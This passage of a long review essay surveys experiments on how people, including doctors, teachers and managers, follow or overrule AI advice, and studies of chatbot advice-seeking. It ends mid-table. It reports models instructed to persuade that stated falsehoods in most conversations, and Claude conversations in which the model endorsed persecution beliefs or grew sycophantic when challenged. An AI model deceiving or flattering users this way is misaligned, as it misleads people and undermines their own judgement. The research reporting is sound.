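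People may also stop checking a system that has been right for months, whereas a participant who catches the chatbot in two mistakes out of seven has a reason to continue. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, even if participants had accepted every wrong answer they saw, their average accuracy with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would have fallen only from 67% to about 66%. However, a single mistake can do serious harm even when it barely changes the average.

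Shaw and Nave had the AI give the wrong answers that people find most tempting. Errors that clash with common sense might have fooled fewer participants, but a mistake in a legal or medical answer may be even harder for a layperson to spot than one in the answer to a trick question about a bat and a ball.

Jones and colleagues instructed the models in their experiments to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to state falsehoods. They stated falsehoods in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer. In the third experiment, some participants got no argument, only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. Of these, 17% gave up their own right answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. An ordinary assistant that is honestly mistaken will usually give reasons, but it isn't instructed to win the argument and may back down when challenged. When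 defending a wrong answer, the models in the experiments conceded in only 8% of conversations, and when they conceded during a disagreement, they almost never changed the participant's mind. The results are therefore a better guide to an adviser with aims of its own than to one that makes honest errors.

Participants in all three sets of experiments also knew little about the questions. They answered 46% of the reasoning problems and about 28% of the film questions correctly, and did no better than chance on Jones and colleagues' two-option questions. High switch rates on such questions therefore don't indicate poor judgement, and we can infer little from them about a director who has sold the same product for ten years.

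Most participants had little money at stake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, and the other two teams paid at most 20 cents per right answer, apart from the lottery. Larger sums might make people check the advice more, but could also make them defer more. In Harvey and Fischer's experiments on human advice, experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the judgements that mattered most.

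An earlier experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, suggests that having something at stake isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. Participants could earn money by deciding well in an uncertain situation, and bad decisions hurt other people as well as themselves. Participants still often relied too much on AI advice, even when it contradicted their own judgement or what they knew about the situation.

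None of these participants was doing a job they had trained for. Researchers have also planted errors in advice to doctors, who have years of practice to help them judge a wrong diagnosis.

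## Trials with doctors, teachers, managers and other professionals

Professionals recognise some wrong AI advice that a layperson would accept, but they still accept a good deal of wrong advice. They also overrule correct advice, sometimes so often that they would have done better to follow the system every time.

### Doctors given flawed diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual medical references. Half of the doctors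 got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

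These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect the doctors' results in those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, where the doctors would have been right about 62% of the time, compared with roughly 90% with sound advice. So they caught many of the errors or never saw them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

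The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study of 72 doctors by the same team, tested a way of reducing the errors.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

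Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the error much easier to see than it was for the doctors, who had to work out for themselves that a diagnosis was wrong. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the five parts of the answer right or wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four parts right, where the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while others saw one with only one part right, where the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. The teachers then graded the exercise themselves.

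When the recommended grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the recommendation came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI system. When it was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI system, a difference that could be due to chance. The recommended grade was the same for both sources, so the 0.2-point gap for harsh grades reflects only deference to the source. Goulas and colleagues report a larger gap of 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and regions, compared with about 14% before adjustment.

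Both figures are small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected regardless of who they thought had made it. Grading only required counting ticks, but when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, their own grades still kept nearly half of the original three-point error. Most of the problem was that teachers stayed too close to the grade already on the page.

It isn't clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues think a strict machine seems competent, and in their statistical analysis the grader's perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying the grades they had just given.

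The AI label clearly affected teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but had no clear effect on those who were older, had only a first degree or were less confident. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper is more cautious, because some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. The teachers' answers did not affect any real pupil's grade, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

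### Radiologists and the model's reasons

Neither experiment tested whether experts can use an AI system's reasons better than laypeople can. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

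Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The single diagnosis raised scores by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but both of these differences could be due to chance. The radiologists followed the model's first choice at these rates, which varied with whether its explanation was sound:

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
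|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% |

The radiologists who did not see a list were far better at telling right advice from wrong than the people who answered reasoning problems with Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Those people followed 80% of its wrong answers. The comparison slightly overstates the radiologists' advantage. They typed their diagnoses as free text, so they matched a wrong suggestion only if they named the same disease, whereas the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people were most likely to think of without it.

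Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases makes a doctor less likely to think of a sixth. But the groups were given different mistakes to judge. The first item on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, while the diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation was wrong in only four, so the 30% in the table is based on four cases.

Part of the 12-point gain also came from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. In the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, radiologists scored 94% with the step-by-step explanation and 96% with the list. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was right, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step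 explanation.

### Doctors and tutors who overruled good advice

An earlier trial, run in late 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found hardly any benefit from access to a language model. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work on up to six difficult cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

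The doctors would apparently have done much better if they had all submitted the model's answers, which scored 92%, but they may not have seen those answers. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own questions, and nine of the 25 with access had used a language model at most once before. The marking also rewarded writing down the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do more quickly than a doctor with an hour for six cases. Some of the gap therefore reflects how the doctors used the model and how the researchers scored the answers, rather than under-reliance.

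A later trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a large benefit. In it, 58 doctors in Pakistan completed training on language models and then diagnosed up to six cases. Those who could use a model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those who couldn't, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). The training may have helped, but both groups received it, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit depended on it. These doctors also had more room to improve, because they scored much lower without a model than the American doctors had. Even those who used the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone.

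Experience can make people worse at using advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had responded well to pupils, with help from versions of GPT-4 that were up to 88% accurate. People did better with the model's help than without it, but worse than the model alone. Those who had never tutored followed its advice more consistently and benefited, while experienced tutors often overruled it when it was right.

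Timing may contribute to this. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Experienced professionals probably form a hypothesis sooner. But a doctor who sees the suggestion first has no independent judgement to compare it with, which is a serious disadvantage if the suggestion is wrong.

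Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that seeing an AI system's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the system's information as independent of their own, when both came largely from the same scan.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system are each right 80% of the time, half of the patients have a disease, and both conclude that a particular patient has it. The odds that they are right are 16 to 1 if their errors are independent, but 4 to 1 if they always make the same mistakes. A radiologist who wrongly assumes independence will be too sure when the system agrees with her, and may skip a test that would have shown they were both wrong.

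### Hiring managers

Overruling advice is harder to judge in ordinary work than in a trial, where the researchers know which advice was right. When a manager rejects an applicant, for example, nobody learns how that person would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found an indirect way to judge it in *Discretion in Hiring*. They studied 15 firms filling jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work, where the typical worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked.

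Workers whom the test rated green stayed 11% longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 20% longer than those rated red. An earlier draft of *Discretion in Hiring* estimated that introducing the test made workers stay about 15% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower test rating while an applicant with a higher one went without a job. Among 445 managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made the most exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. In the firms that measured hourly output, these managers' workers were also no more productive. If the managers had made exceptions because interviews revealed something that the test missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

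This study was observational, and its data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. Another manager might have overruled it because her green applicants were unusually weak that month. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for both possibilities. Even if they succeeded, the result means only that managers who made many exceptions would have done better on average by making fewer, not that every exception was a mistake.

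The exceptions may not all have been errors of judgement. A manager may know that the applicant rated green would stay longer and still prefer someone who shares her hobbies. Telling her how accurate the test is would correct a mistaken judgement, but it would not change this preference, so the firm might have to limit her discretion instead.

### Judges and bankers

Judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial have a similar problem, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms choose whom to detain better than judges do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who were given an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10% did better, which an average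 over all judges would have hidden. The successful judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking details.

Overruling an AI system did little harm in a field experiment on investment advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers at a German savings bank to assess ten personal loans each, once alone and once after seeing the system's estimate of the risk. The loans were real and had already been repaid or defaulted. The bankers earned €10 if a randomly chosen recommendation proved right. Their final recommendations on whether to invest differed from the system's in 30% of cases but were only three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

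There were only two options, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. For every 100 loans, the bankers and the system would have disagreed on 30, with the system right in about 16 or 17 of them and the bankers in 13 or 14, which is close to a coin toss. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the system did, so they had no private information to add. Because the sample was small, the true reduction in accuracy from their changes could have been as much as eight percentage points.

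The bank's customers trusted the advice more if a banker had been involved. Yang and colleagues gave some customers the system's own advice and others the advice that bankers had most often produced with its help. The bankers' involvement did not make the advice more accurate, as each set was right on seven of the ten loans that the customers considered. But customers moved closer to the advice when they knew that a banker had helped produce it, especially for risky loans. A further experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice without making them think it was more accurate. Customers gained from following the advice more closely in this case, but they would also have lost more if it had been bad.

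Professionals can also become less careful when an AI system is good. Yang and colleagues describe a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a high-performing AI system trusted it too much and did worse at screening applications.

### An AI mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Most of these professionals chose between a few options and saw a recommendation for each case. Business owners have to decide what to ask as well as whether to act on the answer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave randomly selected small business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp, and compared their revenues and profits with those of owners without access.

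The researchers found no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. An early version of the paper attributed this difference to struggling owners bringing harder problems to the adviser. The later version found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

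If that is right, the stronger owners were better at recognising which advice suited their business. Cutting prices, for example, may help a shop with healthy margins but ruin one without them. The AI adviser had only the information the owner typed in, so the owner had to judge whether a suggestion suited the shop. However, the researchers couldn't mark each suggestion right or wrong, as they could a diagnosis. The weaker owners may also have chosen sensibly but lacked the money or staff to follow through.

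### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and the pairs did better when the task was to create something, such as a text.

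The effect of combining a person with an AI depended heavily on which was more accurate. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was more accurate, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust themselves and when to trust the system. If so, a professional who gains from an AI system today may start to make its results worse once it becomes more accurate than she is, even if her own skill hasn't changed.

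A little algebra shows why the task gets harder as the system improves. Let q be the probability that the system is right, c the share of its wrong recommendations that the professional replaces with a right answer, and w the share of its right recommendations that she replaces with a wrong one. The pair is then right with probability

q + c(1 − q) − wq

and beats the system only if c ÷ w is greater than q ÷ (1 − q). With a system that is right 70% of the time, she must correct its mistakes at more than 2.3 times the rate at which she spoils its right answers. At 90% she needs a ratio above 9, and at 95% above 19.

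The model was right in 80% of cases, so to beat it, the radiologists with step-by-step explanations had to reject its wrong diagnoses at more than four times the rate at which they rejected its right ones. They rejected 70% of the wrong diagnoses and between 6% and 9% of the right ones. They would therefore have beaten the model if they replaced a little over half of the wrong diagnoses they rejected with the right one. Users of Shaw and Nave's chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, a ratio below 3. At those rates, they could not have improved on a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one.

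Professionals who have information that the system lacks can catch mistakes it had no means of avoiding. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, information about the patient's circumstances improved the radiologists' performance, although the AI predictions did not. The hiring managers also had information that the test lacked, but those who overruled it most did worst. Private information helps only if the professional can judge how much weight to give it relative to the system's record.

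Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't tell when their own reading is better than the AI system's, it is better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the system, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the system's prediction. A hospital would then have to know in advance which kinds of scan its radiologists read better than the system does. It can find this out by comparing past readings with confirmed diagnoses, which is easier than expecting a radiologist to judge it during a case.

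## What people do with AI advice in ordinary use

Researchers could later assess the decisions of the radiologists and hiring managers, though sometimes only indirectly. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, nobody assesses the answer, and the conversation usually ends before the person decides. To learn what happened next, researchers have to ask the person later or look for signs in the conversation.

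### How often people ask

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) estimates from surveys and usage data that up to 20% of language-model users regularly ask for personal advice. An Ipsos survey from the same year, which Maier and colleagues cite, found that nearly one in five of all Britons, not just AI users, turned to AI for personal advice. Neither figure measures how often people followed the advice.

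Counts of conversations give a lower figure. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of 639,000 conversations with its AI model Claude, each from a different person. The 6% and the 20% can both be right. For example, if a fifth of users sought such guidance in three out of ten of their conversations and the rest never did, it would make up 6% of all conversations.

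Health accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Some people told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them, whether Claude's advice is better than their own judgement matters more than whether it is as good as a doctor's.

The share is much larger under a broader definition of advice. David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, told Marketplace (2025) that the biggest use was "practical guidance", meaning tailored advice and instructions. That category includes requests for a workout, where the person may have no view for the advice to contradict. Fortune (2025) reports that people use the consumer versions of ChatGPT mainly for personal and exploratory purposes and Claude mainly for work, so the 6% figure for Claude may understate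 the share for chatbots in general.

### Whether people act on the advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their own health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported back on whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

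Of those who had discussed a personal matter with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, to whom the chatbot had made suggestions about hobbies although nobody had instructed it to.

Neither figure is a switch rate, meaning the share of people with a different plan who changed it to follow the advice. Someone who already planned to see a doctor when the chatbot told them to would be following the advice without deferring to it. Suppose that 76 people in 100 follow the advice, including everyone who had already planned to do the same thing. If 10 had already planned it, 66 of the other 90 switched (73%), but if 70 had, only 6 of the other 30 did (20%). The reported 75.6% is compatible with either switch rate.

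Participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to follow it, which is one sign that the advice did more than confirm people's plans. However, the researchers didn't assign surprising advice at random, so these participants may have differed in other ways.

People also followed advice on serious matters. They did so most often for problems of moderate severity, but 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe still said they had followed the advice. The researchers also had a language model rate the stakes of the advice, based on how consequential the recommended action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the stakes made no detectable difference to whether they followed it.

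Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on AI advice to the stakes. They may be right, but this behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. If wrongly following the advice and wrongly rejecting it both become ten times as harmful, it still makes sense to go with whichever judge is more reliable, the person or the AI. Higher stakes are mainly a reason to check before acting, and someone who checked the advice with a doctor and then took it would also count as having followed it. Most of the matters participants raised were fairly minor.

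Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when the system justified it badly.

All the figures from the trial depend on what participants said they had done. Some may have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone the chatbot had advised to exercise more may have counted a single walk as following the advice.

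### Whether the advice did them good

The researchers had no correct answers to compare the advice against, but they could measure whether people felt better. Immediately after the conversation, participants who had discussed a personal matter scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't. But the same was true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies, so the improvement may have little to do with what the chatbot recommended. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both act on suggestions and feel better a few weeks later.

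The advice may have been useful even though well-being was equal in the two groups. Sound career advice may bring no benefit within three weeks, and good health advice can be unpleasant to follow. The control group had also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

The study also can't show what happens to people who get bad advice, because a filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message.

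### Asking for a verdict or for help deciding

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people word their questions instead of what they do with the answers. In their terms, a person uses a language model as an oracle by treating it as an authority on a subjective personal question. They sorted such questions into four kinds, each of which a person can ask in two ways:

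| Task | Using the model as an oracle | Asking for help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Does this text mean she is upset? | What are some ways to read this text? |
| Judging | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing | Plan my evening | Give me some options for this evening |
| Writing | Write a message cancelling for me | Make my draft shorter |

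A language model classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human annotators more than 70% of the time, about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other. In two public collections of conversations, users treated the model as an oracle in over 90% of their questions about understanding and judging. Requests about choosing and writing split roughly evenly between the two types.

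People may behave differently in conversations they never expected to share, so the researchers also asked users of ChatGPT and Claude to donate data. Participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that labelled every message, and shared only the labels with the researchers. The 52 people who finished had written 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. Over that time, they treated the model as an oracle in a growing share of their questions, asking it more often to make decisions and interpret situations and less often to give them options.

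Before they saw their results, participants ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use, and random guessing among the eight uses would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants ranked asking the model to decide fourth, but it was the most common use in the data. When an oracle use was among a person's actual top three, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the other uses.

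Participants underestimated how often they asked AI for a verdict, which is different from underestimating how much they used AI. Random labelling errors could explain some of the mismatch, but not why it went mostly in one direction. Some participants may have been embarrassed to admit that they asked a chatbot what to do. After seeing the results, 35 of the 52 participants expressed surprise. Nineteen said they intended to use AI less in this way, although 25 thought they were using it about the right amount.

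One participant wrote that, when under stress or facing a big decision, they tended to just ask the AI to decide.

The wording of a question is weak evidence of deference. "Should I take the job?" is quicker to type than a request for the arguments on each side, and the person who asks it may still do the opposite of what the AI advises. Someone who asks for five options may take the first. The donors were also unusual in that they all regularly used AI for personal matters and were willing to share their records. Of 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study.

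### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment, which they define as a person ending up with false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and count it as disempowerment only if it has one of these results.

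The researchers could seldom tell from a log what a person valued, so they mostly looked for conversations that could lead to such a result. In one pattern, Claude agreed with people's theories that someone was persecuting them. In another, people asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted Claude's judgement, although it had heard only one side. In a third, people had Claude write their messages to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

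One Claude model filtered out conversations where none of this was likely, such as technical work. A second, more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. Together with Anthropic's summary, the paper gives roughly these rates:

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
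| Value judgements not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of these, compared with under 1% of those about software development. People usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and rarely objected to what they received.

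Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later told it that they regretted doing so and should have trusted their own intuition. These cases come closest to deference as defined here, because the person apparently had a view and gave it up. But a search for regret misses people who followed Claude against their intuition and were glad they did.

The researchers analysed in the same way more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average where people appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the main signs the researchers looked for.

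People who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. Someone who doesn't know that Claude has misled them has no reason to give it a low rating, so a high rating is poor evidence that the advice was good.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have started to confide in Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

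### A company studying its own product

*Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time. Anthropic also made Claude, the chatbot they studied, and the models that rated the conversations, and it holds those conversations. The researchers published their rating instructions, so others can apply the same test to another chatbot, but outsiders can't simply download the Claude conversations and repeat the count.

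Anthropic has a reason to find few problems, but it published a rise in the number of risky conversations and evidence that its customers liked them, so the results don't look promotional. The accuracy of the ratings is a bigger concern.

Over 95% of the rating model's judgements were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that a human had not called severe. Small errors also matter more when counting something rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, those errors alone would exceed the 1 in 1,300 reported for false beliefs.

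The search for people who treated Claude as their master wrongly included some people who had told Claude to call *them* master. Other errors would make the reported rates too low. The first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

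Anthropic has since let outsiders study its data. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They developed their own research questions, which makes it harder for the company to avoid an awkward subject. But they used Anthropic's tool on Anthropic's records, so a fault in either could affect their results too.

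### What a conversation log leaves out

Suppose the director types "Should I wait until June?", Claude answers yes, and she waits. The log looks the same whether she had already decided to wait, had no opinion or was leaning towards March, but she deferred only in the last case. The log also doesn't show whether June was the better date, so a researcher can't tell from it whether she over-relied on Claude or took good advice.

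People sometimes disagree with the AI in logged conversations. In Anthropic's sample of people seeking guidance, 21% of the conversations about relationships included an objection to something Claude had written, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where the person objected (18%, compared with 9%), so some of these disagreements may have ended because Claude gave way.

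In the same sample, 22% mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere, for example from family, friends or professionals. If Claude and a friend both recommend leaving a job, a researcher can't tell from the log whose advice the person followed.

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes to interview people after they receive guidance. Interviews could establish what people did, but would be less reliable on what they had thought beforehand. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight showed that people who know how something turned out find it hard to set that knowledge aside.

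It is also hard to tell whether ministers, military officers and executives have deferred to AI advice against their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but this doesn't show that AI advice has changed a vote or a policy. Historians can study Kennedy's deference because documents record his doubts about the Cuban landing before he approved it. A minister's chat history would preserve an AI system's advice word for word, making it a better record than the notes that survive from Wake Island, but historians would still need another record of what the minister thought before asking.

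## What reduces mistaken deference

A minister who wrote down her view before asking an AI system might defer by mistake less often, and would also leave historians the record they need. Answering first is one of several remedies that researchers have tested. A good remedy reduces how often people accept wrong advice without reducing how often they accept right advice. A remedy that reduces both may only replace over-reliance with under-reliance, and many of the tests can't distinguish between these outcomes.

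### Answering before seeing the advice

Someone who has to commit to an answer before seeing advice must think about the question, and will notice if the adviser disagrees. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with a simulated AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw a recommendation and an explanation straight away. They also liked the system less. People who enjoyed hard thinking benefited most.

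Newer experiments show that recording an answer before getting advice gives people little protection against a persuasive adviser. All of Jones and colleagues' participants wrote down an answer and how sure they were, yet they often gave up right answers even when they had felt confident. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it can't show whether the step helped a little. Recording an answer first may also lead people to rely too little on advice, since Yaniv et al. found that people made better use of other people's estimates when they couldn't form their own first.

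A written record is useful later, though, if the person also learns what actually happened. A director who writes down her weekly sales forecast and her confidence in it beside the system's forecast will have about 50 comparisons after a year. She can see how often she is right when she feels 90% sure.

### Warnings about mistakes

A warning is much easier to provide than a year of records. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments at Spanish universities and online. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples, each a mixture of dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. The rule was simple. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. An AI system labelled 60 samples and mislabelled ten of them, all with the same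 60–40 mixture of colours.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants gave the AI's answer on the ten samples it got wrong.

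| Experiment | Participants read | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% |
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| Second | No warning | 30% |
| Second | General warning | 17% |
| Third | No warning | 35% |
| Third | General warning | 32% |

The warnings didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on the samples that the AI labelled correctly, but participants could see for themselves that those labels were right. A doctor who can't easily check a diagnosis might respond to the same warning by rejecting some good advice too.

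Vicente and Matute's data don't establish their conclusion that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, because the difference between the 13% and the 20% could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted task. The message also doesn't seem to have worked by correcting people's beliefs about the system. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy followed its mistakes most often, even though they gave the best estimate of its error rate afterwards (22%, when the true figure was 17%).

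The general warning helped in the second experiment and had no clear effect in the third, although the wording was the same. The third experiment compared groups of about 80 people each, so its three-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The true effect could therefore be as large as in the second experiment.

In the third experiment, people who worked without the AI were wrong on only 4% of the samples it mislabelled, while those who saw its advice were wrong on about a third. Over all 60 samples, people without the AI were right 97% of the time, compared with 94% for people with the AI and a warning, and 83% for the AI itself. Participants would have done better to ignore the AI, but people can't learn that from a warning that AI can make mistakes.

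People also kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched it off. On new samples of the same kind, people who had used the AI were wrong 24% of the time if they hadn't been warned and 15% if they had, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unassisted one. But the two groups that had used the AI didn't differ reliably from each other, so this is at most weak evidence that the warning helped.

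### Disclosing how good the adviser is

People can use a track record to tell a good AI system from a bad one, but a general warning doesn't help them do this because it applies equally to both. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had 545 Americans read transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them, with a $3 bonus if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five, and told half of the participants how many it got right.

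| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in own accuracy, hidden | Change in own accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
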